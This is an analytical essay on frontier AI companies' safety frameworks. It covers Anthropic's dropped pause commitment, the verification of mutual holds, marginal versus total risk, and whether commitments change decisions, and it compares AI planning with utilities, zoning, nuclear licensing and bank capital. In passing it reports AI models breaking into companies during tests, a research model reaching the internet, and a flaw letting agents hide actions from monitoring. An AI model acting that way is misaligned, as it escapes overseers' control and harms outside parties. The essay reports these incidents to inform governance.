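Risk Reports would disclose breaches too slowly for many agreements. Under Anthropic's current rules, a report may omit the 30 days before its publication, and the next one may come six months later. A breach could go unreported for about seven months unless the company disclosed it sooner. That delay is 58% of a 12-month hold, which is just short enough, but 78% of a nine-month hold, which is too long. Risk Reports also rely on the company to report its own breach. Embedded evaluators could notice a breach and tell the other developer within days if they had permission to do so and access to the right systems.

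The more a developer gains by proceeding alone, the less time there is to detect a breach. If proceeding alone were worth 10 instead of 4, breaking the promise would yield 1 + 9d, and mutual holding would be stable only when d was below 22%. The developers would then have less than three months to detect a breach of a 12-month hold. The gain from proceeding alone could grow similarly as AI takes over more AI research, because a few months' head start might become very hard to catch up with.

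In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, danger increased as teams learned more about one another's capabilities. A developer that discovers it is slightly behind may cut safety to catch up. Verification should therefore check whether rivals are keeping their promises while revealing as little as possible about who is ahead.

That is difficult under Anthropic's current commitments, since one of them requires the company to know whether it has a lead. They also make the lack of good information more harmful. Two developers following the 2024 clause would both start by holding, and would relax only after seeing the other get ahead with weaker safeguards. Two developers following the 2026 commitments would both start by proceeding, and each could keep going until it had strong evidence that the other was being careful. If neither developer could see what the other was doing, the first pair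 would get 3 each and the second pair 1 each. But a developer following the 2024 clause would get 0 against a rival that secretly proceeded.

### Why small marginal risks add up

Anthropic's 2024 clause and OpenAI's framework both rely on marginal risk, the risk that a company's own model adds. A company can accurately report that its model adds little risk and still contribute to a total risk that is unacceptable.

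Suppose five developers each release a model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and that these chances are independent. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, or 90.4%. The chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%

The fifth developer can point out that the risk was already 7.8% and that its model adds only 1.8 percentage points. But it differs from the other four only in release order, and each of them could treat the others as the baseline. If all five took the same risk every year for five years, the total would reach 40%, even though no single release would have added more than two percentage points.

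The argument is more convincing when the risks overlap. If anyone can already get usable instructions for a particular weapon from a rival's model, a second model that provides them may add very little danger. The argument is weakest for accidents and loss of control, because a second model could also escape and so adds its own risk, even if the rival's model is already badly contained.

Anthropic's original footnote avoided the problem by leaving other companies' models out of the baseline. Version 3.0 allows comparison with those models, though Anthropic must still acknowledge a significant absolute risk. But no one is responsible for adding up the risks from all developers and deciding which of them should stop.

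### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has argued that a commitment to pause unilaterally was never a good idea. In his view, safety frameworks were meant to make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators practices to build on, and create agreement about the risks. None of these goals required a company to stop while its rivals continued.

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy worked best when its goals were ambitious but achievable. To make its models resist jailbreaks that could help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic needed help from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a reason to cooperate. The next capability levels were different because the company expected to need protection against state attackers. Its leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years.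 Karnofsky saw no realistic way to have the security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. According to Williams and Freund, he also claims that the highest level on a security scale developed by RAND, a research organisation, isn't currently possible.

He doubts that such a pause would persuade anyone. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look alarmist while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. The evidence might also be too uncertain to convince others. More than nine months after Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, it still had no compelling proof that the biological risk was high, although it had paid for a large randomised trial. A company that pauses as soon as it can't rule out a danger may have to pause long before it can show others that the danger is real.

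Karnofsky can imagine circumstances that would justify a pause by one company, but he doesn't think anyone can define them well enough in advance. He also doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry, because he believes some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If such a company would rather race than have everyone pause, no verification system can make it keep a promise. The other developers would need a law or some other way to change that company's incentives.

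This is a strong case against an automatic, open-ended pause, but a weaker one against shorter pauses. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, announced nine months after the rewrite, did not obviously make the company look foolish, though it came after a summer of AI break-ins that had made the danger easier to see.

### GovAI's mixed assessment

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change because they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Previously, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger that might have led to action on the collective problem. They don't expect the same effect from a Risk Report in which Anthropic acknowledges a high risk and justifies going ahead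 anyway.

They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it believed it would lose its place at the frontier. It could have kept the commitment and later used the competitor clause, but that would have given it a reason to describe its marginal risk as small even when it wasn't. They preferred the third option, dropping the commitment openly and adding Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They had never thought a pause likely, so they felt less had been lost.

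They still argued that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had by then. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 address part of that criticism. The critics also suggested less demanding promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Competition is a poor reason for Anthropic not to make these promises, because neither would risk forcing it to stop training.

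Their other worry was imitation. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and some might copy the weaker commitment without adding the reports.

### The dispute over a broken promise

Other critics called the change a broken promise. Some recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus, so that it couldn't give in to temptation later. They had expected Anthropic to revise the details of its safeguards but keep the rule that it would stop if those safeguards weren't in place. They added that some people had relied on that rule when deciding where to work. They also rejected the idea that a cautious company must keep up with reckless ones, since a company that moves just as fast may no longer be cautious.

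Karnofsky accepts that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a commitment to pause unilaterally, and wishes it hadn't. But he always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. He adds that METR's original proposal for such policies allowed a developer to continue if less careful rivals rushed ahead, as long as it openly admitted its work was no longer safe.

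The documents support the critics' account of the first year. In 2023, Anthropic described its main requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" and expected most changes to the policy to be incremental. It reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval, but few readers would have taken that as permission to remove the central commitment.

From October 2024 the promise was explicitly conditional, but the condition appeared only in a footnote. The exception is only a partial defence of Anthropic's later decision to drop the commitment, because the company did not rely on it. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule anyway, on the grounds that the situation looked likely enough to prepare for. Changing the rule early was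 more honest than waiting until a valuable model was ready for release, but it also showed that Anthropic could remove the commitment without meeting the conditions of its own exception.

The power to amend the policy therefore matters more than the wording of any competitor clause. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it could announce a weaker rule and begin using it the same day. A notice period of, say, 90 days would give staff, regulators and rival developers time to respond. If Anthropic followed the old rule during that period, its rivals would learn of the change before it acted on it, so it would gain little from being the first to weaken its commitment.

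## Evidence on whether commitments change decisions

A company that can rewrite its framework at any time may still follow it while it is in force, but outsiders have trouble telling whether companies do. The main studies measure what companies write and disclose, and most of the holds of 2025 and 2026 have more than one plausible cause.

### Studies of wording and disclosure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the text of twelve companies' frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did this work for SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. METR compared the same companies' frameworks without scoring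 them, and the Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade developers twice a year.

| Study | Sample and method | What it measures | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, 30 yes-or-no indicators, company publications up to the end of 2024 | Disclosure | Average 53%, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks, 65 weighted criteria | Wording | Median 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
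| METR | 12 frameworks, nine common elements | Wording | Counts only |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Nine companies, 37 indicators, seven reviewers | A mixture of wording, disclosure and conduct | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; Meta D+; Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud D-; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |

A low score in the White House study doesn't show that a company broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues gave a point only when they found the company's own public account of the promised action. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the 16 companies earned about eight of 48 possible points across three indicators. Some may protect their weights well but prefer not to describe how. Others barely develop models. Apple, which came last overall, had signed only five months before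 the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

High scores are no easier to interpret, because a company got the point for testing its models internally even if it had been doing so before it signed. The automated part of the search covered activity from the beginning of 2023, but the first seven companies didn't sign until that July. Wang and colleagues' data can't show what companies did differently because of the commitments, and they recommend that companies report this.

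Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "may consider", so their ratings are a good guide to how much freedom each company has kept for itself. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The researchers concluded that the vagueness makes it difficult to predict companies' decisions or to tell whether they have kept their commitments. Low scores are unsurprising in a young field, since the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

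A company could also raise its score by writing a better document and then ignoring it. The authors acknowledge this, and say they check whether a procedure exists, not how good it is. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Anthropic's score of 34% is for a version of its framework from May 2025, which still contained the commitment to pause.

Developers' rankings depend partly on what a study measures. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta describes its threat scenarios in more detail and Google DeepMind leaves itself more discretion. The Future of Life Institute, which assesses much more than the frameworks, placed Google DeepMind far ahead, with 2.01 grade points to Meta's 1.32.

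The Institute's index comes closest to studying decisions. Its reviewers use public material and companies' survey answers to assess indicators ranging from current harms to governance. They reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The finding is good evidence about companies' decisions to change their pledges, but it doesn't show whether the earlier pledges had ever held back a model. The grades also combine so many indicators that, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions, they don't certify how safely a particular model performs.

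### Alleged breaches and the companies' replies

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group apparently did not file a formal complaint. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, a level that calls for safeguards against both misuse and misalignment of the model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had safeguards against misuse, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced functions. The Midas Project objected that the misalignment safeguards seemed to be missing.

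OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Its tests had found no such autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on indirect tests.

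Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. The Midas Project argued that even an unclear rule should have been clarified before the release. That criticism is fair whichever reading is right, because a company that interprets its rule in the document announcing a release can pick the interpretation that allows the release. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High for hacking without proof, yet it accepted indirect tests as enough to conclude that the model lacked autonomy.

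California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by the end of November.

In September, California announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and it then subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). It sued the company on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and that this was a public nuisance and an unfair or fraudulent business practice (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). He also calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a court to order changes and take away any profits from the practices. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles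 out one company for a problem every major developer has found (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

No court has tested these claims yet. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The state's largest case about a developer's safety promises therefore relies on general laws that apply to any business.

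In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections but without the promised definition. Anthropic called the 2023 text "outdated" and cited its October 2024 revision. It later added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4, although the policy lacked the warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic probably didn't breach the policy in force at the time of the release, because it had already removed the promise. But anyone who had relied on the 2023 version would have been misled, and could have discovered the change only by reading a marked-up copy linked from the version history.

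It is easier to establish that a document is missing. Stelling and colleagues noted that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a report on a model's abilities and limits, although it had committed to sharing test results. A draft of xAI's framework had contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer included them. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. The six companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework and still had none in December 2025 are simpler cases because the missing frameworks require no interpretation.

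### Which decisions the frameworks required

The table sorts the main decisions by whether the developer's framework required them. "None cited" means the company gave a safety reason without citing a rule.

| Decision | Stated reason | Did the framework require it? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It could not rule out help with biological and chemical weapons | Yes | No figure |
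| OpenAI adds safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Treated as High for hacking | Yes for misuse, disputed for misalignment | No figure |
| OpenAI restricts Astra before and at release, August and September 2026 | Possible, later confirmed, Critical hacking ability | Yes, though OpenAI did not halt all development | Delays to parts of the work, and interruptions for some legitimate users |
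| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | Partly, since the pause also covered other models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI postpones its open-weight model, July 2025 | More safety tests | None cited | A launch planned for the following week |
| Google delays Gemini 3 Deep Think, late 2025 | Safety evaluations | Unclear | Unknown |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, February to June 2026 | Hacking ability | No, because hacking is not among its policy's thresholds | Much of a several-month lead, by Amodei's estimate |
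| Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A US government order | No | All users lost access |
| OpenAI stops frontier training, September 2026 | A research model reached the internet | None cited | Up to 11 days |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | None cited | A launch planned for October |
| Meta delays a Muse model, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unknown |
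| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | A higher standard of safety | No | At least six weeks, and more than 100 staff moved |
| Anthropic pauses some general releases, autumn 2026 | Misuse classifiers not good enough | None cited | "Costly delays", without a figure |
| Anthropic narrows its ASL-3 security standard, May 2025 | The relevant threats depended little on sophisticated insiders | Text changed | None known |
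| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026 | A lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace | Text changed | Accusations of a broken promise |

In most cases where a framework clearly required action, the company added protections to a model and then released it. No framework clearly required the longest known stops, on Mythos and on pretraining. This suggests that written thresholds have so far influenced how companies release models more than whether they stop. The sample is small and includes only cases that companies chose to announce, so the pattern may not last.

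In several other rows, the stated reason may explain only a little of the decision. Altman had a good safety reason for postponing OpenAI's open-weight model, since anyone would be able to download the weights and OpenAI could not recall them. But he had already delayed the model in June because of an unexpected research result, and Aidan Clark, who led the work, said the team wanted a model it was proud of "along all axes". Moonshot AI, a Chinese rival, released its own strong open model on the day of the second announcement, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Greek news site Liberal.gr. OpenAI may have wanted both a safer and a better model. *AI Roundup 147* mentions only that Gemini 3 Deep Think was delayed for safety evaluations, so it is unclear whether Google found a problem or simply finished its tests late.

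The June shutdown had the clearest cause. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone after the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including some Anthropic employees, according to Sherwood News. Anthropic's framework played no part, and the order took effect faster than any review under a framework would have.

### A delay after the commitment had gone

Anthropic delayed pretraining nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause. The delay is evidence that a company will sometimes hold back even when no rule forces it to. Anthropic could choose the length and purpose of the delay, and it acted before anything had gone wrong with the model. A rigid rule might have taken effect too late, or required a pause so long that the company looked for a way around it.

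Because Anthropic had removed the rule, outsiders could not have predicted this delay from its policy, or used the policy to object if the delay had never happened. Anthropic has also published no standard for ending the delay, so a rival that wanted to match it would not know what standard to meet.

The voluntary six-week delay may be a real sacrifice, but it may also be much shorter than the old policy would have required. Once Anthropic had declared its research threshold met in November, the old rules might have left it to choose between using the exception for competition and accepting a pause that Karnofsky thought could last for years.

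The old commitment may still have influenced the delay. Karnofsky credits the earlier policy with getting departments to cooperate on safeguards, and that experience may have made the 2026 delay easier to organise. By changing a company's staff and habits, a commitment can still have an effect after the company deletes it.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Knowing whether a framework changed a decision requires knowing what the company would have done without it. Companies rarely publish their original schedules, so outsiders usually learn of a planned date only when the company announces that the date has changed.

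Counting delayed releases would be misleading even with complete records, because a framework that works well may cause no delays. Anthropic had been building the ASL-3 protections for at least seven months when it released Claude Opus 4 with them in place. If the policy made the company start early, it succeeded without causing a delay that could be counted. A developer with no safety standards would also have no such delays.

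Companies themselves supply the reasons for their decisions and much of the evidence that a hold achieved its purpose. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws its agents found before it resumed training on 1 October. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

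Legal pressure coincided with OpenAI's summer holds. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states criticised the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. OpenAI announced its two-week pause 14 days later. Its framework, the break-in and the prospect of lawsuits each gave it a reason to act, and any one might have been enough.

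Security and commercial interest are just as hard to tell apart. Mathur reported that the restricted computing clusters Anthropic is building to protect its weights will also protect its algorithmic secrets. Any company would want that protection. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. New shareholders might dislike the delay, but they might also value a company that seems less likely to suffer a disaster. thezvi writes more generally that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing because it is forced to "in ways that are not obvious".

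Strict safeguards can help a large developer compete against smaller ones. OpenAI complained about the cost of its new security standards while proposing that California tighten its law. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune (2026) that competitors may be less able to absorb such costs. OpenAI's concern may still be sincere, but adopting a costly safeguard doesn't prove that a developer is motivated only by safety.

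Comparing how companies responded to incidents might show whether the wording of their frameworks affects decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have different frameworks, and all have reported models that took unplanned or forbidden actions during tests in 2026. But the incidents differed in severity, and the companies didn't disclose them in the same way. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google revealed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May only after the Wall Street Journal inquired. With only four companies and such uneven disclosure, a comparison could suggest explanations but is unlikely to establish which is right.

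Comparisons within a company are more promising. After determining on 7 August that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools but kept the narrower rule for Sol. That finding explains the difference more easily than the Hugging Face break-in, the legal pressure or the bad publicity, which affected the whole company. OpenAI might have monitored Astra more closely even without a framework, because it was the more capable model, but this is still the best evidence that a written threshold changed what a developer did.

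Better evidence would require a record made before the decision. A developer could give an embedded evaluator its planned training and release dates and the safeguards it expected to have by then. The evaluator could later report which dates changed and which review caused each change. California's lawsuit may be more useful for past decisions. If it forces OpenAI to hand over internal documents, they could show whether staff cited the framework when arguing for a hold or only later, when explaining the hold to the public.

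## Comparison with planning in other sectors

In many American states, an electric utility has to tell a regulator how much it expects demand to grow and how it will meet that demand, years before it needs the new supply. Anyone can later compare the plan with what the utility did, which is rarely possible with an AI developer. Florida's rules for land development, American nuclear licensing and bank capital rules also make growth depend on capacity or safety. Whether a similar arrangement could work for AI depends on six things:

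- whether growth and safety share a unit of measurement
- whether anyone can forecast growth
- whether there are known ways to meet the safety requirement
- whether an outside authority can refuse permission
- whether rivals have to follow the same rule
- whether the danger begins only when someone uses the finished product

### How electric utilities plan for peak demand

Power plants take years to build, and utilities have historically been able to store very little electricity, so they usually have to generate it when customers use it. Brattle's *Electricity Demand Growth and Forecasting in a Time of Change* gives these as the reasons planning ahead matters more to utilities than to many other industries.

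This planning produces an integrated resource plan. *Best Practices in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Wilson and Biewald, 2013) defines it as a utility's plan for meeting its forecast peak and total demand, plus a reserve margin. The utility can add supply, for example by building a power plant, or reduce demand, for example by helping customers insulate their homes.

Suppose a utility expects demand to peak at 10,000 megawatts in five years and keeps a 15% reserve for breakdowns and forecast errors. It will need 11,500 megawatts. If the plants still running by then can supply 10,300, it is 1,200 short. A programme that cuts peak demand by 400 megawatts reduces the shortfall by 460, because the utility also no longer needs the 15% reserve for that demand. It has to build or buy the remaining 740.

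State rules add detail to this calculation. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Content of an integrated resource plan*, a utility must submit a range of demand forecasts and look for the mix of resources with the lowest reasonable cost. Kentucky's regulation, as reproduced on Justia, requires utilities to file a new plan every three years. The state's utility commission can then question them, invite comments and have its staff write a report. Under a rule text from the Missouri Public Service Commission, the commission also checks the reserve margin. Some commissions can reject a plan and others can only comment on it, but a commission can often refuse to let a utility charge customers for a plant the commission considers unnecessary.

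According to the Kentucky Legislature, a utility in the state that wants an exception to part of the rule must ask at least 90 days before its plan is due, and the commission decides within 30 days. OpenAI, by contrast, settled the disputed meaning of its own rule for GPT-5.3-Codex in the safety report it published with the model.

Utilities measure both customer demand and plant capacity in megawatts, but AI developers have no common unit for comparing a model's hacking skill with the monitoring needed to make that skill safe. Some of the utilities' method still applies. A utility's reserve margin serves the same purpose as the safety margin in Anthropic's first policy, or the extra months a developer might allow for an error in its forecast. Limiting who can use a model, or cutting off its internet access, resembles reducing demand because it leaves less risk for the remaining safeguards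 to control.

Electric utilities' demand forecasts are often wrong, even though demand usually changes by only a few percent a year. *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (2018) examined forecasts that twelve utilities in the western United States made in the mid-2000s. Most overestimated growth in both total consumption and peak demand.

Errors of this kind would be much larger in AI. If a utility expects demand to grow by 2% a year and it grows by 1%, the forecast is about 10% too high after ten years. If a developer expects effective compute to grow 6-fold a year and it grows 9-fold, the true figure after two years is 2.25 times the forecast (81 ÷ 36). The developer's error is also more dangerous, because a developer that underestimates its models may reach a threshold before the safeguards are ready, whereas a utility that overestimates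 demand leaves its customers paying for plants they don't need.

*Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) concluded that accurate forecasts may matter less to what utilities buy than people generally believe, because other factors may drive those purchases. It recommended prioritizing managing uncertainty over developing more complex forecasts. This suggests that planning can still be useful to AI developers when their forecasts are poor, but it also raises the concern that a company can file a plan and then base its decisions on something else.

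### How Florida ties development to public facilities

Florida's concurrency rule requires certain public facilities to be available by the time a new development needs them. Local governments apply the rule using their own standards. One local code, reproduced in Zoneomics' *Concurrency*, requires each facility to have enough available capacity to meet the demand a project would add. Another code, in Zoneomics' *Concurrency Management*, requires the applicant to prove that the project complies. Any permit must then match the certificate of concurrency issued for that application.

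Suppose a town's sewage works can treat 5 million gallons a day. Existing buildings produce 4.2 million, and the town has promised another 600,000 to approved projects, which leaves 200,000. A developer who wants to build 500 homes, each producing 300 gallons a day, needs 150,000 and gets a permit. A second developer with an identical project finds only 50,000 gallons left and has to wait, build fewer homes or help pay for a larger sewage works.

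A town that knows the capacity of its sewage works can refuse a permit for homes that would exceed it, even if they would add no more sewage than an earlier development. AI developers that rely on marginal risk can argue that a model adds no more risk than an earlier one, because nobody refuses the model that would take the total too high. To set a similar limit for AI, someone would first have to decide how much total risk is acceptable and then measure each model's share.

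If an owner asks for a new zoning category without proposing a particular building, the code in the first Zoneomics document requires the town to assume the permitted use that would place the greatest demand on each facility. An AI developer could likewise assess a model by the most dangerous use that its planned access would allow. This would matter most for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can't limit access after release.

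Florida has changed which facilities the rule has to cover, as successive editions of the statute show.

| Edition | Facilities that the rule covers throughout the state |
|---|---|
| Florida Statutes' *Concurrency* (1998) | Roads, mass transit, sewers, solid waste, drainage, drinking water, parks and recreation |
| Florida Statutes' *Concurrency* (2005) | Transportation including mass transit, sewers, solid waste, drainage, drinking water, parks and recreation, schools |
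| Florida Statutes' *Concurrency* (2011) | Sewers, solid waste, drainage, drinking water |

The shorter list was still in force in Florida Statutes' *Concurrency* (2026). Florida Statutes' *Concurrency* (2020) lets local governments apply the rule to other facilities, so some may still require enough road capacity, though the state no longer makes them.

The rule remained mandatory for services that a new house needs from the first day. It became optional for roads, parks and schools, where shortages build up gradually and the remedies can be expensive. The road requirement was meant to control growth, but it can push building outwards because spare road capacity is often at the edge of a town.

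AI developers could likewise keep safeguards that are easy to maintain and drop those that would delay a valuable model. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when it kept its existing protections but gave up its commitment to pause until future ones were in place. The main difference is that Florida's legislature had to change the law, while Anthropic could change its own policy.

### How a nuclear reactor gets permission to operate

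Until 1989, an American reactor needed one permit for construction and another for operation, according to Nuclear News' *NRC okays fuel loading at new Vogtle unit* (2022). A company could therefore finish an expensive plant and still face a dispute over the requirements for running it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can now issue a combined licence that covers both stages and sets the final requirements before construction.

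It licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia this way in February 2012. The process has five main steps:

1. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must carry out, with the result that each must produce. By law, these acceptance criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, as its licence requires.
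2. The company builds the reactor, carries out the tests and reports the results to the NRC, whose staff inspect the work.
3. At least 270 days before it plans to load fuel, the company gives the NRC a date, which it then updates every 30 days.
4. At least 180 days before that date, the NRC publishes a notice. People whose interests operation might affect have 60 days to request a hearing. They must offer evidence that the reactor fails or will fail one of the criteria, and that the consequences would undermine public safety.
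5. The NRC decides whether the reactor meets all the criteria. Until it finds that they are met, the company may not operate the reactor.

The US federal regulation *Operation under a combined license* (eCFR) sets the hearing and notice rules. Its prohibition covers operating the reactor, not loading fuel, but the NRC authorised both together at Vogtle. Unit 3 had to pass 398 items before either could happen, according to AllOnGeorgia. The company finished them on 29 July 2022, and the NRC made its finding five days later. Unit 3 was the first reactor to reach that point with a combined licence (NRC, 2022). The NRC authorised Unit 4 the following July and said lessons from Unit 3 had helped the review (NRC, 2023).

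If the NRC grants a hearing, it can let the reactor run in the meantime, provided this would still adequately protect the public. The criteria expire after the final decision, and other rules apply to later changes at the plant. A newer set of licensing rules, also in the eCFR, keeps the ban on operating before the finding.

This process is a useful model for AI because it settles what counts as ready before the company has a finished reactor it wants to run. OpenAI's treatment of Astra was closer to the system before 1989, because OpenAI published its Critical standard only when it was ready to release the model.

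The criteria for Unit 3 of the Vogtle nuclear plant checked whether the company had built what it was licensed to build. According to NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022), the finding that the criteria were met rested mainly on the company's own notifications and on inspections by NRC staff. Such checks work because the company and the NRC both know what a correct pipe or pump should do. An AI developer has no comparable plan of the finished model. It chooses the data and training methods, then has to discover what the model can do. The next model may also differ from the last far more than Vogtle's fourth reactor differed from its third.

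The project also ran late and over budget despite its firm criteria. The reactors came into service about seven years late, and their cost more than doubled, to over $30 billion. In June 2022, two of the plant's co-owners sued Georgia Power in a dispute over costs. The acceptance criteria alone did not cause this, but a company under so much financial pressure has a strong reason to want a quick approval, which makes it more important that someone else decides whether to grant it.

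A reactor that matches its approved design can still fail in an event its designers did not plan for. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's connection to the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

### How capital rules limit bank lending

A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its owners if it sold everything it had and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Since 1988, the Basel Committee, in which central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, has set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets. Countries now require more than this minimum.

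A bank first multiplies each loan or other asset by a risk weight, which is higher for riskier assets, and adds up the results. It can then work out the limit:

maximum risk-weighted assets = capital ÷ minimum ratio

A bank with $10 of capital and a minimum capital ratio of 8% can hold up to $125 of risk-weighted assets ($10 ÷ 0.08). It can lend $125 at a risk weight of 100%, or $250 at a weight of 50%, because only half of each loan then counts toward the limit.

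If the bank loses $2 of its capital, the limit immediately falls to $100 of risk-weighted assets, so the bank has to raise more capital, sell some assets or lend less. Each additional $1 of capital raises the limit by $12.50. No AI developer has a formula for how much more capable a model may become after a given improvement in safeguards.

The formula works only if the risk weights are accurate. Before the financial crisis of 2008, American banks generally gave ordinary home mortgages a weight of 50% and mortgage-backed securities with the highest credit ratings a weight of 20%. A bank needed $4 of capital to hold $100 of mortgages, but only $1.60 to hold $100 of the securities. Some reduction was justified because other investors took the first losses on the securities. But many of the ratings were far too optimistic, and banks had been able to cut their capital requirement by 60% while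 remaining exposed to the housing market.

Later rules let large banks use their own models to estimate some of their risks. This could make the risk weights more accurate, but it also rewarded a bank for finding that its assets were safe. In 2013, the Basel Committee compared 32 large banks and found that differences in their methods could move some banks' capital ratios by as much as two percentage points from a benchmark of 10%.

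Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under standards the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard method. If the standard method gives $200 and the bank's models give $110, the bank has to use $145. An 8% capital requirement then comes to $11.60 instead of $8.80.

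AI developers have a similar conflict of interest because they choose many of the tests used to classify their own models. A regulator could set a standard test as a minimum. A developer could then use its own evidence to move a model into a more dangerous category, but could move it into a less dangerous one only within limits. This wouldn't require a formula as neat as the bank's, but someone would still have to write a test that models couldn't easily learn to pass.

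A standard measure can also miss the risk that matters. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The risk weights on those bonds mostly reflected the chance of default, which was very low. OpenAI's capability thresholds could similarly miss risks from persuasion, which they don't cover.

### The six points compared

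| | Electricity | Florida land development | Nuclear power | Banking | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common unit | Yes, megawatts | Yes for each facility, such as gallons a day | No, a list of criteria | Yes, dollars adjusted for risk | No |
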